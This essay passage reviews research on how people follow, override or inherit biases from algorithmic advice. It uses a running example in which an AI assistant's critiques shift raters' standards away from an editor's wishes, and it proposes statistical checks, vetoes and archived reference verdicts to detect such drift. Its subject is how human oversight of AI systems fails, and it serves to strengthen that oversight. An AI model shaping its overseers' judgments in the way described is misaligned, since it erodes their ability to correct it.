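Spanish police use VioGén, an algorithm that estimates the risk that a woman who has reported violence will suffer it again. Officers can raise the risk score by hand, but AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* cites a 2014 study which found that they kept the algorithm's score in 95% of cases. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* gives the same figure, as do officials in The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), so all three figures may come from the same count. A summary of the Eticas audit in the AI Incident Database says officers raised the score even less often when they felt overworked.

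The low override rate doesn't mean the scores were reliable. About 14% of women with a low-risk score reported further harm. A judicial review of 98 killings found that 55 of the women had been scored as negligible or low risk. The review covered only cases that ended in death, so it can't show how often officers should have intervened.

American judges override recommendations much more often. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, describes the first randomised field trial of a risk score for defendants awaiting trial, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges who saw the score followed its recommendation 70% of the time, but their rates of wrongly lenient and wrongly strict decisions were not significantly different from those of judges who didn't see it. The review finds no sign of over-reliance in the court studies, and in one of them the recommendations lost influence over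 time.

Judges' overrides varied in quality. In a study of 62 judges, the ones who did better than the algorithm were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances. Judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which barely predicts misconduct. In another study, overrides tended to lengthen the sentences of Black defendants.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, tested required oversight more directly. They asked 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking, in Italy and Germany, to choose between 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. Some chose alone, while others saw recommendations from either a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and Germans.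 The applicants were real people who had already done a task, and the professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed on it.

The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one, but didn't follow either very often. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Yet the advice still changed whom they favoured, from women without AI to men with the discriminatory AI. A high override rate therefore doesn't show that people are resisting an AI's bias, because they may override the wrong recommendations. Gaudeul and colleagues found that the professionals used overrides partly to follow their own discriminatory preferences.

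Researchers disagree about whether people can pick out the recommendations that deserve a veto. Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, many of which rely on people's power to override the algorithm, and concluded that people typically use it in harmful ways. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI.

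De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff who screened calls to a child-maltreatment hotline followed an algorithm less often when it displayed an incorrect risk score, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They may have managed this because they also had information from the call. In *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022), merchants at a car-parts retailer did harm on average when they overrode the machine's demand forecasts, but they seemed to have an advantage on products for which the machine had little past data. People may override well when they have information that the machine lacks.

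### Deciding before seeing the advice

If advice distorts judgment, an obvious remedy is for people to decide before they see it. Mitchell and colleagues report that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision when they see it before forming their own. *Man and machine* cites a laboratory study in which participants changed their predictions about defendants in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. The experts in the EduPanel study, who also scored first, noticed many errors but seldom revised.

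People who decide first may also ignore good advice. In another laboratory study from the same review, people with algorithmic advice predicted better than people without it, but still did significantly worse than the algorithm. None of these studies compared the two orders in one experiment, so it is uncertain how much the order matters.

The editor can't form her own view of 10,000 summaries in advance, but she can write down her standard before she sees how the raters have been deciding. This takes about an hour and gives the developers something to compare with the raters' standard. The developers should make the comparison themselves rather than rely on people to remember what they wrote. The professionals in Gaudeul's experiment stated their preferences at the start and saw them in a table, and the AI still influenced their choices.

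### The editor's vetoes in a month

Suppose the changed standard affects 400 of the month's verdicts and the editor reads 2% of all summaries, together with the raters' verdicts. She notices the problem in 44% of the affected ones she reads, and vetoes the verdict in 21% of the cases she notices. The expected number of vetoes is

400 × 0.02 × 0.44 × 0.21 ≈ 0.74.

She reads 8 affected summaries, notices something wrong with three or four, and vetoes fewer than one. The 44% and 21% come from EduPanel and are only illustrative, since the experts there were revising their own scores rather than overruling someone else's verdict. Even if she noticed and vetoed every affected verdict she read, she would correct only 8 of the 400.

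The number of vetoes is also a poor warning signal. At these rates, there is a 48% chance that she vetoes none of the affected verdicts in a given month. If the developers initially thought there was a 50% chance that the standard had changed, a month without such a veto should lower that only to 32%, even if she would never veto a verdict over length under an unchanged standard.

Other vetoes make the signal harder to see. Suppose she also objects to 10% of the 192 unaffected verdicts she reads, and again vetoes 21% of those she objects to. That adds about four vetoes a month, so only about one veto in six concerns the changed standard. The developers would probably correct each verdict separately without seeing a pattern.

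The editor could read more, but she would have to read 27% of all summaries to make ten relevant vetoes a month. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) calculated how much human review AI systems would need to qualify for use in checking patient records. Two systems that were right 72.8% and 72.5% of the time on their own needed people to review 39.2% and 29.6% of cases, respectively, to qualify at a target of 76%. The editor loses 4 points of accuracy to the changed standard, which is close to the gap those systems had to make up, but she reads only 2% of summaries.

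### A standard in one sentence

A changed standard is also hard to recognise in a single verdict, because each verdict may look defensible. The same difficulty arises in hiring, where recruiters follow biased AI recommendations 90% of the time, according to Norton (2026), in *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which participants picked three of five candidates to interview. The four qualified candidates had equal credentials, so any three of them were a reasonable choice, and racial bias could appear only across many choices.

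The developers can look for such a pattern in verdicts they already have. Gaudeul and colleagues estimated how much each characteristic of an applicant affected the professionals' choices. A similar model for the editor's raters would be

probability of acceptance = a + b × (long summary) + c × (number of omissions) + d × (number of factual errors).

Here b is the effect of length when omissions and errors are the same. If the raters followed the editor's standard, b would be clearly negative, and c would be close to zero for omissions she doesn't mind. Under the changed standard, b is near zero and c is strongly negative.

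One month's verdicts are enough to estimate this. Suppose half the summaries are long, the two halves are otherwise alike, and raters used to accept 80% of each. If the changed standard adds 200 acceptances of long summaries and 200 rejections of short ones, the acceptance rates become 84% for long summaries and 76% for short ones. This 8-point gap is about ten times its standard error.

The developers can then state the result in one sentence: "Raters reject short summaries for leaving things out, and do not mark summaries down for length." The editor can read this in a few seconds, and if she rejects it, her veto covers all 400 verdicts. Even if her chances of noticing and acting are still 44% and 21%, she has a 9% chance of correcting all 400, which averages 37 a month. That is fifty times as many as before, because she no longer has to come across the affected summaries herself.

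She should also have a much better chance with a sentence, since she can tell that she dislikes long summaries without opening a report. If she has a 90% chance of noticing the problem and an 80% chance of then acting on it, she has a 72% chance of stopping the changed standard in the first month. The sentence describes what raters do now, whether or not they did it before they had the assistant, so she could also use this veto to catch the moved reference.

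Gaudeul's experiment gives some reason for doubt. The professionals saw the AI's preferences in the same format as their own, including how much gender counted, and the researchers warned them that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate. They still followed the generic AI as often as the fair one. But they could accept or reject only individual recommendations, and nobody asked whether they approved of the AI's preferences as a whole. In later interviews, some said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, which is less of a problem for an editor who decides on her own behalf. Her developers should ask for an explicit yes or no to each sentence. No one has yet tested whether people answer that question better than they judge single cases.

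The method also misses any feature that the developers leave out of the model. Counting the topics that the assistant's critiques mention could help the developers choose which features to include. For example, if hundreds of critiques discuss omissions and none discuss length, the model should include length.

A standard against leniency is harder to write. The developers could tell the user that raters accept nearly every hard summary the assistant recommends, and she could forbid raters to accept summaries they can't check. But that rule wouldn't identify the wrong acceptances, and it would also block correct ones.

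The wording also matters, because the editor might approve "Raters reward thorough summaries" without much thought, even though it describes much the same behaviour. The developers should therefore write the sentences themselves, without the assistant's help, and state what raters give up as well as what they reward.

### Informed and uninformed vetoes

Suppose another sentence reads "Raters accept figures that contradict the main text of the report." The raters do this because they have learned from the assistant that the technical appendices contain later, corrected figures. The editor doesn't know this, so she mistakes it for carelessness and vetoes the sentence, which brings the old errors back. She could avoid this by asking for the reason first. But the reason would come from the assistant, so she would depend on its explanation just as the raters do, and her veto might no longer be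 independent.

One reply is to separate questions of fact from questions of what she wants. She may be wrong about the appendices, but no explanation can show that she secretly likes long summaries. She knows her own preferences better than the assistant does, and the retailer's merchants seemed to override well when they too knew more. Separating the questions protects her against much of the changed standard, but they sometimes overlap. If the assistant tells her that readers misunderstand short summaries, it gives her a factual reason to change her preference, and she may be unable to check it.

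Another reply is to show the editor the evidence without the argument. Yudkowsky lists opening both boxes and letting Fred look as one way to help him. The developers could show her the appendix page with the corrected figure, just as they trace a rater's reversal to a passage someone can check. For a preference, they could show her pairs of summaries of the same report, one that the raters accepted and one that they rejected. They should draw the pairs at random instead of letting the assistant pick them. Showing her the evidence works well for length, but less well for an appendix she can't understand, which a specialist may need to explain.

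The developers can also limit the harm from a mistaken veto by making it easy to reverse. Her "no" takes effect at once and restores the previous rule while someone independent of the assistant checks the facts. If the appendix rule corrected 100 verdicts a month and the check takes two weeks, vetoing it by mistake leaves about 50 verdicts uncorrected. Failing to stop the changed standard results in 400 wrong verdicts a month, and more once the summarising model has learned from them. Yudkowsky wanted a similar asymmetry in his AI, which should be cautious about "yes" and "listen carefully for 'no'". The case for an easy veto is weaker with a finished system, because refusing a whole version also discards its improvements.

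If the specialist could overrule the editor after the check, she would not have a veto, so he should report what he found and let her decide again. She may still refuse the appendix rule, and her summaries will then contain outdated figures. Yudkowsky did not think that deferring to Fred always helps him. A genie that explains why Fred's wish is dangerous, but grants it anyway when he insists, does not help him. The editor's veto differs from such a wish because it only restores the rule her raters followed before, while a wish can cause a new kind of disaster.

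## When unassisted judgment itself changes

Most of the checks on the editor's raters at some point use verdicts given without the assistant as a fixed standard. But the same raters may use the assistant on other days, and their unassisted judgment can change. They can improve with practice, lose skill because the assistant has been doing part of the work, or start applying the assistant's standard when they work alone.

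Carry-over changes the unassisted judgments that serve as the reference. As long as the raters favour completeness only when they see the critiques, a spot check that sorts disagreements by length can detect the difference of 4 in 100 with about 685 pairs. If, some months later, the raters apply the new standard to half of the affected summaries even when they work alone, the difference falls to 2 in 100, and detecting it takes about 2,350 pairs. If they apply it to all of the affected summaries, the difference disappears and the spot check cannot detect the change at any sample size.

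Throughout this time, 400 verdicts a month still depart from what the editor wants. Developers who follow the monthly results would see the gap close and might well conclude that the raters had learned to resist the assistant.

### Practice

Google DeepMind ran a third wave of the fact-checking experiment in *Human-AI Complementarity* with raters who had more practice. Unassisted raters judged 82.7% of all sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% in the first wave. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, their accuracy was 74.1%, compared with 67.3% in the second wave. The selected evidence that had helped raters in the second wave no longer made a significant difference. Raters who saw the assistant's full output, including its verdicts and confidence, scored 70.0% on those sentences, significantly worse than raters working alone (p = 0.004).

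The accuracy of 70.0% is almost 3 points above the unassisted accuracy of the second wave but 4 points below that of the third, so whether it is good or bad depends on the reference. Developers who collected unassisted verdicts only once and kept using them as the benchmark would have approved a form of assistance that was making their raters less accurate.

Practice may not explain the whole improvement. Anyone in the pool of raters could join the third wave, including people who had used the assistant in earlier waves or had done fact-checking for other teams. The experiment therefore can't separate the effects of practice, a different mix of people, and what raters had learned from the assistant.

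### Lost skill

The best-known evidence on lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system to mark suspicious growths on the screen, with the system on some days and off on others. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without it, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

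With the AI on, the rate was 25.3%. Someone who looked only at the later period would credit the AI with a gain of 3 points, although the doctors had done at least as well before they had it. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that earlier randomised trials overstated the benefit of AI because doctors in the unassisted arm may also have become used to it.

However, the study compares different patients at different times. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the fall in detection. But busier doctors may have hurried, and the researchers had no data on how long the examinations took. The fall was 15 points among the five women doctors and 3 points among the fourteen men, so a few individuals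 may account for much of it.

A newer Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
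|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first stage and the last. But the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%, and the less experienced doctors had gained well over a year of practice in the meantime, which could hide a loss.

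Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies differ because the Polish doctors still used AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If so, the loss may be temporary. The editor's raters are in the Polish doctors' position, because those who give unassisted verdicts normally use the assistant for the rest of the week.

New raters may never learn to judge without assistance. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a randomised trial by Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz on what they had learned, the assisted engineers averaged 50% and the others 67%. The assisted group did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors, the skill a rater needs most.

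### Bias that outlasts the assistant

Loss of skill leads a rater to make more mistakes of many kinds, while carry-over leads him to repeat the assistant's mistakes. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) had people classify images of invented tissue samples by whether they had more dark or light cells. A simulated AI gave correct advice on 50 of the 60 samples and wrong advice on the ten with 40% dark cells.

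In one experiment, people misclassified 35% of those samples with the advice and 18% after the researchers withdrew it. People who never had the advice misclassified about 5%. In another experiment, the error rate fell only from 37% with the advice to 33% without it. About four in five participants in that experiment had noticed that the AI made mistakes.

Samples with 60% dark cells should be about as hard to classify as those with 40%, since the majority is equally small. People who had lost the AI's help made only 1–2% errors on the 60% samples, so they had not simply become careless. They also tended to follow the AI's bias on samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, for which it had never given advice. Even when people worked alone first, their error rate rose from 7% to 37% once they received the advice.

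Carry-over also affects spot checks in which raters record their own answer before they see the recommendation. In an experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), people judged whether sets of twelve faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were sadder. Each person gave an answer, saw the verdict of an AI biased towards "sad", and could then change their answer.

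Before working with the AI, people answered "sad" 49.9% of the time. While they worked with it, their first answers were "sad" 56.3% of the time, rising to 61.4% in the last block. They gave these first answers before seeing the AI's answer for the same set, so they must have learned the bias from earlier sets. People paired with human partners showed no such change, though those partners were also less biased than the AI.

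People can learn good judgment from an AI in the same way. In a second task, participants estimated how many dots were moving to the right, and an accurate algorithm reduced the average error in their own estimates from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than a biased one, but Glickman and Sharot found that both had influenced them equally. The editor's developers therefore can't find carry-over by asking raters whether the assistant has affected them.

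The faces experiment also shows how training can enlarge a small bias. The AI had learned from people who answered "sad" 53% of the time, but it answered "sad" 65% of the time. When the researchers trained it on random answers with the same 3-point lean, it answered "sad" every time, because the lean was the only pattern it could learn. Verdicts on hard summaries are also noisy, so a model trained on them could exaggerate a slight lean in the same way.

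All these tasks were new to the participants. Raters with an established standard may resist better, but they also use their assistant for months.

### Ratings of an unchanged idea

People's standards can change even when nobody recommends a verdict. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas from 0 to 10 in two waves, typically about three weeks apart. Each wave included six AI-generated ideas and one human-written idea, which was the same both times. Participants had not been told to expect the repeat.

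Between the waves, the researchers tuned the system that selected the AI's ideas to match the first set of ratings. The newly selected ideas scored 0.29 points higher, which would normally count as progress. But the unchanged idea also rose, by 0.44 points. Subtracting that rise from the AI's gain leaves

0.29 − 0.44 ≈ −0.15,

so the apparent gain disappears.

The tuning may still have worked. The rise in the unchanged idea's ratings was not statistically significant, and the confidence interval for the corrected result runs from −0.77 to 0.45, which includes a real improvement. Each participant rated only one repeated idea, and people were so inconsistent that a change of less than about 4.4 points by one person could be noise. The study shows that a rise of 0.29 is poor evidence of progress unless someone has checked whether the raters have become more generous.

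Zhang and colleagues found no significant change in how much weight the participants gave to originality, clarity and other criteria. If anything changed, it was their general leniency. The editor's problem, however, is a change in weights. The developers could detect that the editor had become more lenient by repeating a single summary, but to detect a change in weights they would have to repeat a set of summaries that differ in length and completeness.

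### Keeping an older reference

The developers can archive unassisted verdicts, but only before the raters first use the assistant. The archive needs a random sample of summaries, the raters' verdicts and reasons, and some verdicts from the editor.

Every few months, raters judge archived summaries again, without the assistant and without seeing the old verdicts. The developers mix these summaries in with new ones so that raters don't treat them differently. Because the summaries are the same, a change in the verdicts can't come from a change in the material, as it could in the Polish clinics. Each summary should go to a rater who hasn't judged it before.

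With the lower rate of random disagreement, about 685 pairs of old and new verdicts would be enough to detect the moved reference, and the editor would judge only the roughly 96 summaries on which the two verdicts differ. She would side more often with the old verdict if the reference had moved, and with the new one if the raters had simply improved with practice.

The archive's verdicts on hard cases may have been wrong from the start, and its summaries gradually stop resembling current ones. A group of raters who never use the assistant, like the unassisted group in the tissue experiment, provides a more current reference. The developers should choose these raters at random, give them the same instructions as everyone else, and keep them out of discussions with assisted raters.

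Even raters who never receive assistance aren't completely isolated from its effects. The summarising model learns from the assisted raters' verdicts and writes longer summaries, which these raters then read every day. They may come to see long summaries as normal without ever seeing a critique.

Regular periods without the assistant might preserve skill. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), a letter about the Polish study, recommends scheduled practice without AI and separate audits of work done with and without it. The letter doesn't treat every loss of skill as harmful, since doctors who leave some of the searching to AI may attend better to other parts of the examination. Likewise, the editor's raters might stop checking figures and get better at judging emphasis. That could be a good trade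 for daily work, but their unassisted verdicts would become a poor reference for errors in figures.

The Polish doctors already had regular days without AI, and their detection rate fell on those days. The Norwegian results suggest that longer breaks may work better, but they may restore attention more easily than they remove a learned bias. Warnings are another option. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that they reduce the bias people acquire in a tissue-classification task like Vicente and Matute's. However, raters in *Human-AI Complementarity* received several warnings that the assistant could mislead them, and its full output still did harm. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both colonoscopy studies, told Scientific American that there was no established solution to lost skill.

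### Separating the assistant's influence from ordinary change

Raters' standards can change for reasons unrelated to the assistant, such as new instructions or a run of complaints from readers. The developers can estimate the assistant's effect on those standards by comparing the change among raters who use it with the change among raters who never have. Statisticians call this method *difference-in-differences*.

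Suppose both groups judge the same long archived summaries, working alone, before the assistant arrives and again six months later.

| Raters | Accepted before | Accepted six months later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the assistant in their daily work | 80% | 87% | +7 points |
| Never use the assistant | 78% | 81% | +3 points |

The estimated influence of the assistant is

(87 − 80) − (81 − 78) = 4 points.

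Comparing the assistant's users before and after would give a change of 7 points, but 3 of those points are ordinary change. Comparing the groups only at the end would give a difference of 6 points, but the users were already 2 points more lenient at the start. If the users also accept 87% of these summaries when they have the assistant, a spot check on them would show no lean.

The calculation assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the assistant. This would be false if the never-assisted raters improved faster because they got more practice working alone. It would also be false if the assistant had influenced them indirectly, through the longer summaries, in which case part of their 3-point change would be due to the assistant and the estimate of 4 points would be too low.

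The method also needs many verdicts and more than a few raters. With random disagreement of 5 in 100 in each direction, detecting the 4-point influence with 80% power would take about 1,440 long summaries in each group. If only five people never use the assistant and one of them changes his habits for private reasons, the group's average could shift noticeably, however many summaries he judges.

The result doesn't show whether the change is for the better, so the editor still has to decide which verdicts she agrees with.

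### When the user changes her mind

Giving last year's judgments so much authority may seem wrong, because the editor's own judgment can change. She might learn that half-page summaries often mislead her readers, and decide that she wants longer ones. Raters who accept longer summaries would then be following her wishes, but a comparison with the archive would classify their verdicts as drift. *Human-AI Complementarity* cites the continuing evolution of human values as a reason to keep consulting people.

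An archive can therefore show that a standard has changed but not that the change is a mistake. If the editor's intention is whatever she currently prefers, her present view is enough to answer that question. If it is what she would want on reflection, how she came to that view also matters, and the developers can collect evidence about this.

Her change of view is more likely to be independent of the assistant if she has a reason for it that she can check without the assistant, such as complaints from readers about missing information. A general feeling that short summaries look careless would be weaker evidence, especially if it appeared after she had read hundreds of critiques about omissions. Colleagues reaching the same view without having seen the critiques or the longer summaries would also be evidence of an independent change.

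The developers could also test the influence on new raters. They would randomly assign half of them to receive critiques that list omissions and the other half to receive critiques that point out unnecessary length. All the critiques would be factually correct. After some weeks, both groups would judge the same summaries without assistance. If each group cared most about the kind of flaw its critiques had mentioned, the assistant's choice of topics would be enough to produce the new standard. This wouldn't prove that the editor's own change had the same cause, but it would give her a reason to reexamine it.

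She could do that by spending a few weeks away from the assistant's critiques and then comparing pairs of archived summaries, one long and one short. The developers should hide her old verdicts until she has chosen, then show her those verdicts and the results of the test on raters. If she still prefers the longer summaries, they should record her new standard with its date and start a second archive. They should keep the first archive in case she later wants to know how far her standard has moved.
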